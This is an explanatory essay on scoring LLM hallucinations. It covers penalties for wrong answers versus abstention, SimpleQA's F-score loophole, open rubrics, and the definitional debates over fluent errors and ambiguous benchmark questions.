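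## Should a wrong answer score worse than no answer?

Whichever definition of hallucination a tester uses, most readers see one headline score, and developers compete to raise it. That score is usually accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. It gives one point for a right answer and zero for any other response, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

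If wrong answers lose no points, a model that knows none of the birthdays it is asked about still gains by guessing. If it guessed random dates on 3,650 such questions, it would earn about 10 points and give about 3,640 wrong answers, and it would rank above a model that declined to answer any of them.

Kalai and colleagues prove the general case in their *Nature* article. They assume that the grader gives 1 or 0, that every abstention gets 0, and that at least one response gets 1. The model may be very unsure which response that is, but the possible responses' chances of getting 1 must add up to at least 1, so some response has a chance above zero. That response has a higher expected score than abstaining, so abstaining is never the best strategy under accuracy scoring. The incentive to guess is larger in multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of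 the time.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The nine included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; SWE-bench, where models have to fix real software faults; and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-level questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with faults such as hallucinations, so "I don't know" could still score lower than an invented answer. Kalai and colleagues chose these benchmarks for their influence, so the result describes the scores that developers advertised in 2025, not benchmarks in general.

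HLE also publishes a calibration error, which compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy, but this measure doesn't necessarily penalize wrong answers. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration error of zero.

### Choosing a penalty

The classic remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If a model has probability p of being right, then:

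expected score from answering = p − (1 − p)L

The expected score for answering is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). This threshold, t, is the confidence above which answering has a higher expected score than giving no answer.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds (t) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for 75% as 2. A penalty of 2 gives a threshold of about 67%.

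A tester can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention instead, giving 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the scores used in the first scheme, so both schemes rank models in the same order.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that every sensible three-way scheme comes down to a single threshold, the confidence above which answering scores better than abstaining. This threshold can be low. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) offers 4 points for a right answer and deducts 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one, which gives thresholds of 11%, 20% and 33%. With a deduction of 1, a blind guess among four options would gain points on average. The test removes the right option from every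 question, and its simplest instructions don't mention that the right option may be missing, so a model that guesses may be applying the scoring rule sensibly.

The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. Ravikumar rescored the SimpleQA results from 2024. The table shows scores for five of the eight models, in points per 100 questions, with each model's rank among all eight in brackets.

| Model | Accuracy (L = 0) | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 2 |
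|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 (1st) | −5.4 (1st) | −53.5 (5th) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 (2nd) | −22.6 (6th) | −83.4 (6th) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 (3rd) | −7.2 (2nd) | −43.3 (3rd) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 (7th) | −13.6 (4th) | −32.9 (1st) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 (8th) | −14.5 (5th) | −34.1 (2nd) |
| A model that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude 3 Sonnet rises from seventh to first because it declined three quarters of the questions. A model that always abstained would beat all eight at either penalty, since answering raises a model's total score only if it gets more than a share t of its attempted questions right, and the best of the eight got 47% right. Ravikumar calls a leaderboard with such a winner "decision-theoretically right and useless as a capability signal", and recommends publishing scores across a range of thresholds.

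Today's best models clear higher thresholds. Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67 on AA-Omniscience, which uses a penalty of 1. The same answers would score about 43 at a penalty of 3 and about −29 at a penalty of 9. By this last measure, someone who needs answers that are right nine times out of ten would do better with no answers to questions this hard.

### The flaw in SimpleQA's F-score

Wei and colleagues wanted one number that would reward both knowledge and caution. They used an F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers among all questions and right answers among attempted questions. If C is the number of correct answers, A the number of attempted questions and N the number of all questions, then:

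F = 2 / (N/C + A/C) = 2C / (N + A)

A guess adds 1 to A, and with probability q it also adds 1 to C. The expected score after the guess is (2C + 2q)/(N + A + 1). The guess therefore raises the expected score whenever q is greater than C/(N + A), which is F/2.

A guess raises a model's F-score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score, so weaker models have more incentive to guess. This threshold can never be above 50%, and for most models it is far lower. Wei and colleagues, who credit Kalai with spotting the problem, show only that a guess with a better than even chance of being right always helps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F-score of 35.0%, so any guess with more than a 17.5% chance of being right would have raised it. For Claude 3 Haiku, with an F-score of 8.2%, the threshold was 4.1%.

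If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had guessed on every question it declined and been right 20% of the time, its F-score would have risen from 35.0% to 35.9%, but its wrong answers would have risen from 36.1% to 64.1% of all questions. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, its score would have fallen from −7.2 to −28.2.

Wei and colleagues suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers, which would avoid this loophole, though they accept that its size would be somewhat arbitrary. At a penalty of 9, none of the eight models they tested would have scored above zero.

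### Stating the penalty in the question

If a test deducts points for wrong answers without stating the penalty in advance, a model cannot adjust how readily it answers. Larger penalties favour models that abstain more often, so developers have reason to dispute whichever value the tester picks. The right value also depends on what the model is used for. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a false figure for the number of people a lift can carry.

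One proposal, called an open rubric, is to state the scoring rule in the question. In one version, a correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one earns −1, and the instruction is to abstain if the answer is less than 50% likely to be correct. When there is no penalty, the instruction is to make a best guess. Several human exams have also printed the deduction for wrong answers in their instructions, including India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT.

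Because an open rubric states the penalty for a wrong answer, one model can score best at every penalty by guessing when there is none and abstaining when it is high. Kalai and colleagues (2025) call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check for it by comparing right and wrong answers at different stated thresholds, without asking the model for a confidence score. Kalai and colleagues also want developers of established tests such as SWE-bench to adopt open rubrics, because they expect a separate hallucination test to have little influence alongside a dozen accuracy scores.

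Telling a model how it will be scored can change how often it guesses. With no stated rule, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions and so answered fewer correctly than o4-mini, another small OpenAI model. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that abstaining earned nothing, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of questions and answered 21.8% correctly, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other responses stayed the same, only about 9% of its extra guesses were right, so most of its original abstentions had avoided wrong answers.

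### The case study

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether the choice of score would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer; otherwise, the user gets "I don't know". In February 2026 they ran this consistency check on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models.

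Each cell in the table gives the result without the check, then with it. The first two columns come from questions with no stated rule. The shares of wrong answers can be calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.14 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
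| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.15 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers by about two thirds, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1, the check improved every model's score.

The penalty itself accounts for most of this reversal. When Kalai and colleagues deducted a point for each error without telling the models, the check still raised Gemini 3 Pro's score, from 0.43 to 0.52. Telling the models about the penalty improved their scores even without the check, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4.

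The check also helped slightly when the stated penalty was zero, raising Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.73. But the rule did not allow abstaining in that case, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The finding that the safeguard helps at every penalty therefore combines results from two different safeguards, withholding doubtful answers and choosing between answers.

At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the instructions gave them the threshold. They would have scored higher by declining every question. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

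### Whether models act on a stated penalty

An open rubric is a fair test only if models can follow it, and in two other studies from 2026 models responded much less to the scoring rules. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on HLE, a subset of GPQA and a set of school mathematics problems, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, but the models still answered almost every question. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made hardly any difference.

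The models' stated confidence did contain useful information. Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to it themselves, withholding any answer whose confidence fell below it. On HLE, at penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average score of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's average rose from −0.69 to almost exactly zero, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. None of the ten scored above zero, so abstaining on every question, which scores zero, would still have been slightly better.

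Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of the wording. The main experiment used 12 versions of four small open models and the rule from the *Nature* article. With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have increased it.

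The models were already abstaining on 93% of questions at the 50% threshold, so there was little room for an increase. But that can't be the whole explanation, because abstention was far lower without the added line, and raising the threshold then reduced it by 5.5 points. A model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at every higher one, but Moon found that the models failed to do so on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one model failed on 40%.

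A tester who saw only the 91% might conclude that the models had become careful because errors were heavily penalized. Moon therefore recommends reporting how often a model abstains, which questions it answers, and whether its decisions change with the threshold.

These results don't contradict the case study, because the models differ. Moon gave the same rule to four of the small models on questions from SimpleQA Verified. None abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%, whereas the four leading models generally did. Differences in wording may explain less of the gap from Wang and colleagues' results, since Kalai and colleagues found similar performance in a small comparison where the prompt stated error penalties instead of abstention rewards. None of the three studies included the leading models of late 2026, so it is still unclear how well those models follow a stated threshold.

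### Tests that now penalise errors

The simplest version, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, is the most widely used. AA-Omniscience uses it for its net score, and Anthropic reports a net accuracy score for its own models on closed-book questions. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its accuracy was therefore higher, but its net score was slightly lower.

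Other tests change more than the penalty for wrong answers. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) scores the probabilities a model gives to all the available answers, so that confidence in a wrong answer lowers the score more than uncertainty does. In a trial on 12 existing benchmarks, all six models scored below zero on half of them. The FACTS leaderboard takes a milder approach and, according to Ravikumar, reports both a model's accuracy and how often it hedges.

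A net score is an open rubric only if the model is told the penalty. It also sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, which is low for medical advice and perhaps too high for someone trying to remember the name of a film.

### The case against penalties and stated rules

People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. Such tests could also measure whether a model recognises for itself that a mistake about a lift is more serious than a mistake about an acronym, which tests with a stated rule cannot. But testers would first have to agree on how serious each mistake is.

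Both kinds of test are worth keeping. A test that doesn't state its scoring rule is the better guide to what an ordinary user will get. One that does is more relevant to a company building a product on a model, because the company can write a threshold into the standing instructions for every conversation.

Abstaining also withholds some right answers. In the case study, the consistency check removed about 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions for Gemini 3 Pro. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. For GPT-5, the check removed about 7 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so it would be worthwhile even if a wrong answer did only a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. Most people would probably accept either tradeoff for medical questions, but not necessarily for a quiz.

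Briefly's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds* summarises a commercial objection from Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield. Xing expects users to abandon a chatbot that admits ignorance even 30% of the time, and argues that the changes would also raise costs. The consistency check would raise costs, because it needs two answers and a comparison for every question. The prediction about users depends on what they ask, since everyday questions should prompt far fewer refusals than a deliberately difficult test such as SimpleQA.

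Another objection is that developers can reduce guessing without changing the benchmarks. Ravikumar accepts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have already done so through later training, but argues that accuracy scores still encourage guessing. As evidence, Ravikumar cites a test of unanswerable questions on which training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. That average covers only two pairs of models, so it is weak support for the claim that benchmarks must change first. The proof about guessing shows which behaviour maximises accuracy, but not how far developers train models to behave that way.

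Penalizing wrong answers could also hide unequal service across languages. A model that knows less about medicine in Swahili than in English should decline more questions in Swahili, and declining them improves its score under such a penalty. But it might also decline Swahili questions it could have answered, and an overall score would not distinguish the two cases. Ravikumar recommends publishing each language's abstention rate and accuracy on attempted questions, using questions of similar difficulty. If the model declines more often in Swahili but is also more accurate when it answers, it is probably withholding answers that Swahili speakers could have used.

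## Does it matter whether an error is fluent or nonsensical?

A response can miss the designated answer without looking like an answer at all. Suppose again that the correct birthday is 3 October, and that a model gives one of these four responses:

- "15 June", a well-formed but wrong date
- "The capital of France is Paris", a fluent and true reply to a different question
- "born born born born born"
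- "xq7 vv#2 kd"

The table shows whether each response is a hallucination under the four definitions. The re-asking column assumes that the model doesn't express doubt in its other responses either.

| Response | Any miss | Confident wrong answer | Re-asking test | False claim in a reference world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reply to another question | Yes | No | Yes | No |
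| Repeated word | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Random characters | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Only the wrong date counts as a hallucination under all four. Liu and colleagues define hallucination in terms of the world that an output implies, and random characters imply no world. *HalluScore* has a second label, faithfulness hallucination, for responses that do not address the user's question, which would probably cover the last three rows. Its annotators pass a clumsy response that contains the right answer, so poor fluency alone is not a fault.

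The re-asking column is more surprising. Kim and colleagues treat a response as confident unless it explicitly expresses uncertainty. A string of random characters contains no such expression, so under a literal reading of the rule it counts as a confident error.

### From looping translations to plausible falsehoods

Ji and colleagues recount that "hallucination" began as a favourable term in computer vision, where it described software that sharpened images or filled in missing parts. Translation researchers later used it for a fault. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material".

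In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) counted any severely inadequate translation as a hallucination, "fluent or otherwise", and described two main types. Detached hallucinations are fluent but unrelated to the source. In their example, a German sentence about strict checks was translated as a speech beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". Oscillatory hallucinations contain repeated phrases. For example, a sentence about the production of 30 million pizzas was translated as rambling text that kept repeating "the us" and "has been in".

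Fluent and nonsensical errors can have different causes. Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to a translation model's training data, about 12% of the total. When they paired each of 21 English sentences with 1,000 unrelated German ones, the model translated a remark about an unpleasant situation as a fluent sentence about a football player. When they instead paired each of 21 German sentences with 1,000 unrelated English ones, the model translated the same remark as a loop of repeated text.

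*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* includes both fluent and nonsensical hallucinations. Professional translators examined 3,415 German-to-English translations, most of which automatic checks had flagged as suspicious, and found 294 hallucinations, of which 208 were fluent and 86 were loops. A mistranslated name or date did not count, because it is a failed attempt to translate the source rather than a departure from it. For the birthday question, this definition would include the off-topic sentence and the repeated word but exclude the wrong date. Hallucinations seem much rarer in translation than in summarisation. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) suggests that translation leaves a model less freedom, but the narrower definition must also account for some of the difference.

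In their 2022 survey, Ji and colleagues defined hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They added that hallucinated text seems fluent and natural, and that researchers already called bland, incoherent or looping text "degeneration". Random characters fit the definition because they are nonsensical, even though they don't seem fluent. "Nonsensical" is also ambiguous, because a grammatical sentence can be senseless. For example, one of the loops in the translation study reads "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

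Later definitions increasingly require fluency, though *Valuable Hallucinations* (2025) still includes nonsensical content. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) requires the text to be fluent and syntactically correct but inaccurate or unsupported. In OpenAI's announcement of their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". Of the four birthday responses, only the wrong date meets that definition.

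The change can affect comparisons over time. Requiring fluency would have reduced the translation researchers' count from 294 to 208, a drop of 29%, with no change in the translations.

### The main inequality, with and without nonsense

The birthday bound described earlier follows from a more general inequality. Kalai and colleagues prove it by comparing two tasks, producing a valid response and recognising one. Write V for the set of valid responses to a question and E for the set of wrong ones. In the recognition task, half of the examples come from the training text, which in this theory contains only valid responses, and half are random draws from E. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a response if it gives that response a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of wrong responses, and otherwise rejects it. Then:

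error rate ≥ 2 × misjudged share − |V|/|E| − δ

The misjudged share is the proportion of examples that the model sorts wrongly, and δ measures miscalibration, as before.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the correct date, which makes up half of the examples, so the misjudged share is one half. Here δ is zero, so if the correct date is the only valid response, the inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

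The proof deals separately with the two ways of misjudging an example:

- **Accepting a wrong response.** Each wrong response has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the recognition task, but the model produces an accepted one with a probability above 1/|E|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misjudged share.
- **Rejecting a valid response.** The model produces the valid responses it rejects at most |V|/|E| of the time in total. If they are common in the training text, a calibrated model must still give a similar amount of probability to responses below the cut-off. Most of that probability has to go to invalid ones.

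Most possible strings of characters are gibberish, and the theory can handle them in two ways. The simpler version leaves them out, so every remaining string is plausible and is either valid or an error. "Plausible" is a loose standard here, since the Kalai and colleagues preprint includes "Greatings. How kan eye help?" among its examples of errors. The other version divides all strings into nonsense, plausible errors and valid responses. Its error rate includes both nonsense and plausible errors, while the recognition task contains no nonsense. The inequality still holds because the second part of the proof shows only that the model assigns probability to invalid responses, whether they are nonsense or plausible errors.

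For the same reason, the three-part version does not give a lower bound on the rate of plausible falsehoods alone. Suppose the model in the example gives 5% of its probability to garbled text, spread thinly over many strings, and the rest evenly to the 365 dates. Its total error rate is 99.74%, still above the bound, but it gives a wrong date only 94.7% of the time. Subtracting the probability of nonsense from the original bound gives a bound on plausible errors. This correction is negligible if models rarely produce nonsense, but that does not follow from the theorem.

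### Why misspellings disappear more readily than wrong birthdays

Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. A model that learns them can tell "Greetings" from "Greatings", so it misjudges few examples in the recognition task, and the inequality gives no reason to expect many errors. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so knowing a million of them does not help a model work out one it has never seen.

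OpenAI's announcement compares this to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled examples, software can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it could never learn to work out a pet's birthday from its photograph.

A low bound alone does not guarantee good spelling. The rest of the explanation is that pretraining rewards accurate prediction of every token. Learning a spelling pattern improves predictions across a huge number of documents, while learning a birthday that appears once improves them in only one.

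A pattern also doesn't help if the model cannot represent it well. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, it answered 2 or 3, but there is only one. The model receives the word as the chunks D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

Some spellings are arbitrary, just as birthdays are, so a model that has rarely seen the surname "Sugeno" may misspell it as "Sugano" for much the same reason that it gets an obscure date wrong.

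### How well readers notice fluent errors

The best argument for including plausibility in the definition is that "15 June" gives the reader no sign that it is wrong, whereas "xq7 vv#2 kd" is unlikely to mislead anyone. Obvious failures are also easier for software to detect. In the translation study, one rule flagged translations that repeated a four-word phrase far more often than any phrase was repeated in the source. All 32 translations it flagged were looping hallucinations, though it missed the other 54 loops. Another rule flagged identical translations of different sentences, a sign of fluent but unrelated output. Of the 47 translations it flagged, 37 were not hallucinations, and it caught only eight of the 208 fluent hallucinations.

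There is less evidence on human readers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators became less able to recognise chatbots' errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent. This directly supports the argument, but it does not show how many fluent errors people miss in everyday use.

Surveys cannot fill that gap, because people can report only the errors they noticed. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. Of those who had, 58% said they recognised hallucinations mainly by the poor quality of the content, which would miss well-written falsehoods. One participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

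People can do well when they are looking for falsehoods. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people judged whether tweets were true. Their scores for recognising false tweets were 0.92 for tweets written by people and 0.89 for tweets written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The gap does not measure the effect of fluency, since people write fluently too. The task was also easier than judging a chatbot's answer about an obscure birthday. A false tweet may conflict with something the reader knows, but even a careful reader who doesn't know the birthday can detect a wrong date only by looking it up.

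*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) concludes that how users interpret hallucinations remains "largely unmeasured" in research. It is reasonable to treat fluent errors as more dangerous than gibberish, but there is no reliable figure for how much more dangerous they are.

### Plausibility or confidence

Plausibility is hard to grade because it depends on who is reading and how carefully. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund". Both are wrong, but ChatGPT's answer fits the initials and Claude's doesn't. A hurried reader might find both plausible, while one who checked the letters would reject Claude's immediately.

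A more basic objection is that almost everything a current model writes is fluent. Kim and colleagues argue that surface plausibility therefore "draws no useful boundary". Kalai and colleagues likewise state in a 2025 preprint that leading models rarely produce nonsense, but they give no measured rate.

Standard tests rarely have a separate category for nonsense. Under SimpleQA's rules, random characters neither give nor contradict the designated answer, so the grader should mark them as not attempted, the same category as "I don't know". A published abstention rate could therefore include some nonsense.

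In Humanity's First Exam, a reliability test by Kelly and colleagues (different from Humanity's Last Exam), only 2% of the failed responses hit the length limit, as an endless loop would. This is consistent with the claim that nonsense is rare, but it is not a direct measurement. Some of those responses may simply have been long, and some responses classed as wrong answers could have been short nonsense. The rate of nonsense would also depend on the settings, because a high enough temperature makes unlikely tokens so common that any model's text becomes incoherent.

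Kim and colleagues replace plausibility with confidence because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it. This is essentially the old argument for plausibility, applied to a feature that still varies between answers. For example, "15 June" and "possibly 15 June, but I'm not sure" are both fluent, but only the second includes a warning that the date may be wrong.

Confidence is a more useful criterion than plausibility for today's chatbots, but unlike plausibility, it does not rule out nonsense. The random characters, for example, express no doubt because they have no meaning. A tester could exclude such responses by also requiring an answer to make a claim that addresses the question. This would hardly change a leading chatbot's results, but it could matter for a small or unfinished model that often gets stuck repeating itself. For such a model, the tester should report nonsense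 separately from errors like a wrong birthday, because a developer would need to fix it differently.

### The "bullshit" argument

Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow argued in 2024 that "hallucination" is the wrong word and that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's bullshitter is indifferent to the truth, unlike a liar, who pays attention to it in order to hide it. The Glasgow philosophers argue that ChatGPT's purpose is to produce convincing, human-like text, not to represent the world. "Hallucination" suggests faulty perception, but a language model perceives nothing and produces false sentences by the same process as true ones.

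"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes two forms of bullshit. The "soft" form requires only indifference to truth, and the paper firmly concludes that ChatGPT produces it. If the program has no intentions, it cannot intend to tell the truth, and if it has intentions, its design directs them towards sounding human. The "hard" form also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. The paper suggests that ChatGPT may produce this too, but accepts that the claim depends on controversial views about whether a program can have intentions.

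On this view, a convincing style is central, and an answer need not be false to count as bullshit. "3 October" is as much bullshit as "15 June", because the same process produced both. The label applies equally to a model that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 10% of the time, so it cannot be used to measure error.

Routledge (2025) objects in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* that indifference to truth is not enough to make a statement bullshit. Routledge argues that bullshit also requires an ulterior motive, which a chatbot lacks. An actor rehearsing a script, for example, is indifferent to whether the lines are true but is hardly bullshitting. The comparison is imperfect because a theatre audience knows that the lines are fiction, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a person's birthday expects a fact.

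Routledge's other objection is stronger. A compass responds only to a magnetic field, yet it helps people find north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" makes the sentence true, so a system that predicts words can track truth indirectly. How well it does so depends on its training data and later training. The journal version of the reply, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025), argues that earlier responses by Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan did not fully answer the Glasgow argument on its own terms.

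In the SimpleQA experiments, answers that models gave more consistently or more confidently were more often correct, which supports the compass comparison. This does not show that models care about truth, but a tester can count a model's wrong dates without settling that question.

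## Which questions have a single correct answer?

A tester can mark "15 June" as wrong only because the question about the birthday has one right answer. Many questions have several right answers, or none. Questions about birth dates are close to ideal. For example, Haas and colleagues kept this question in SimpleQA Verified: "On what day, month, and year was Algerian artist Mohammed Racim born?" It names one person, specifies the format of the answer and concerns a fact that cannot change.

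The questions in this table are harder to grade.

| Problem | Question | Why one designated answer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Several right answers | In what year did Zhu Qizhen ascend to the throne? | The Chinese emperor did so twice, in 1435 and 1457. |
| Unstated precision | Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet? | "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right. |
| A fact that changes | Who is Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy*? | The answer depends on the season. |
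| Conflicting sources | When did Richard Nixon retire from the US Naval Reserve? | History.com and Wikipedia give different dates. |
| Hidden ambiguity | When did the first Harry Potter film come out? | It premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. |
| False premise | In which year did Mohammed Abdu sing with Umm Kulthum? | They never performed together. |

The emperor example comes from *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese counterpart to OpenAI's SimpleQA. The film example comes from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), an early study of ambiguous questions, and the singers example comes from *HalluScore*. Wei and colleagues discuss the other three in their paper on SimpleQA.

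Whether a question has a single correct answer often depends on one phrase. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes using a language model to make clear questions ambiguous by deleting the words that pin down the answer, such as a year, a place or an edition number. If we delete "in 2010" from the question about the IEEE award, every past winner becomes a correct answer, including John J. Hopfield.

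Conversely, a wrong answer may be the right answer to a related question. *GT-FENG* (2026) sorts wrong answers by checking whether they would be correct for another date or jurisdiction. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 305% for a Massachusetts pregnancy limit when the designated answer was 205%. Because 305% is correct elsewhere, the error suggests that the model mixed up two rules instead of inventing a number. The evidence is weaker when a figure has several matches. A wrong answer of 41% for Oklahoma matches both Iowa's current standard and Oklahoma's 2018 standard, so a tester cannot tell whether the model confused the states or the years. Some matches will also be coincidences, especially if the tester compares the answer with a long list of percentages.

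### How common ambiguity is

Min and colleagues paid people to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches paired with answers from Wikipedia. In the two parts of the data they checked most carefully, 51% and 56% of the questions had more than one answer.

They also classified the causes of ambiguity in a sample of 100 questions, some of which had more than one. The most common cause, found in 39% of the questions, was an unclear event. For instance, a question about when two television characters get married could refer to their informal wedding in season 5 or their legal one in season 7. In 27%, it was unclear what to include, such as whether a bonus episode counts towards a season's total. Another 23% involved shared names, and 13% had answers that depended on when the question was asked.

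Someone who has only the question would miss much of this ambiguity. The annotators usually had to run several searches and read several pages to find it, and even then they often found different answers. Min and colleagues compared the lists from annotators who had worked separately and measured agreement of only 60.8, where 100 means identical lists. A question writer with one web page open could easily miss a second answer.

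In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers call questions ambiguous too readily. They define a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta are capitals of different Georgias, while "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all true at once. They reclassified 206 of the *AmbigQA* questions as unambiguous, including one about the location of the oldest bristlecone pine, whose answers were a peak, a state and a country. The finding that more than half of searches are ambiguous therefore depends partly on how ambiguity is defined.

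Lee and colleagues' definition makes sense for deciding when a chatbot should ask what the user means, but an answer key needs a stricter one. Zhu Qizhen took the throne in both 1435 and 1457. The two dates don't conflict, so the question "When did Zhu Qizhen take the throne?" is unambiguous under their definition. But if the key listed only 1435, a model that answered 1457 would be marked wrong.

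### How SimpleQA's makers excluded such questions

Wei and colleagues hired people, whom they call AI trainers, to write SimpleQA's questions to five criteria:

- **A single answer.** The question had to fix the scope of the answer, so trainers wrote "which city" or "which company" instead of "where", and "what year" or "what date" instead of "when".
- **An answer that does not change.** Questions about television and sport usually had to specify a season or another point in time. Trainers could not simply add "as of 2023", because that would have made the questions sound contrived.
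- **Evidence.** The trainer had to link to a web page that supported the answer.
- **Difficulty.** At least one of four responses from OpenAI's models had to be wrong.
- **Answerable by the end of 2023.** This made the test fairer to models whose training data ended at different times.

ChatGPT checked the draft questions for faults such as missing units, and trainers revised the ones it flagged. A different trainer then answered each question without seeing the original answer, and judged whether the question had one indisputable answer that would not change over time. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if the two trainers' answers matched and their sources included at least two different websites.

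The two-website rule partly protects against errors in Wikipedia, which was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. These contradictions affect 4.0% of the *AmbigQA* examples. But a second website doesn't help if its writers copied the fact from Wikipedia.

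Wei and colleagues estimated how many faults remained by having a third trainer answer 1,000 of the finished questions. The automatic grader marked 56 answers wrong, and the researchers examined each one. The grader was mistaken in 15 cases. In another 13, the trainer had answered only part of the question or contradicted the source they cited. The remaining 28 were due to faults in the test, which gives an error rate of about 3%.

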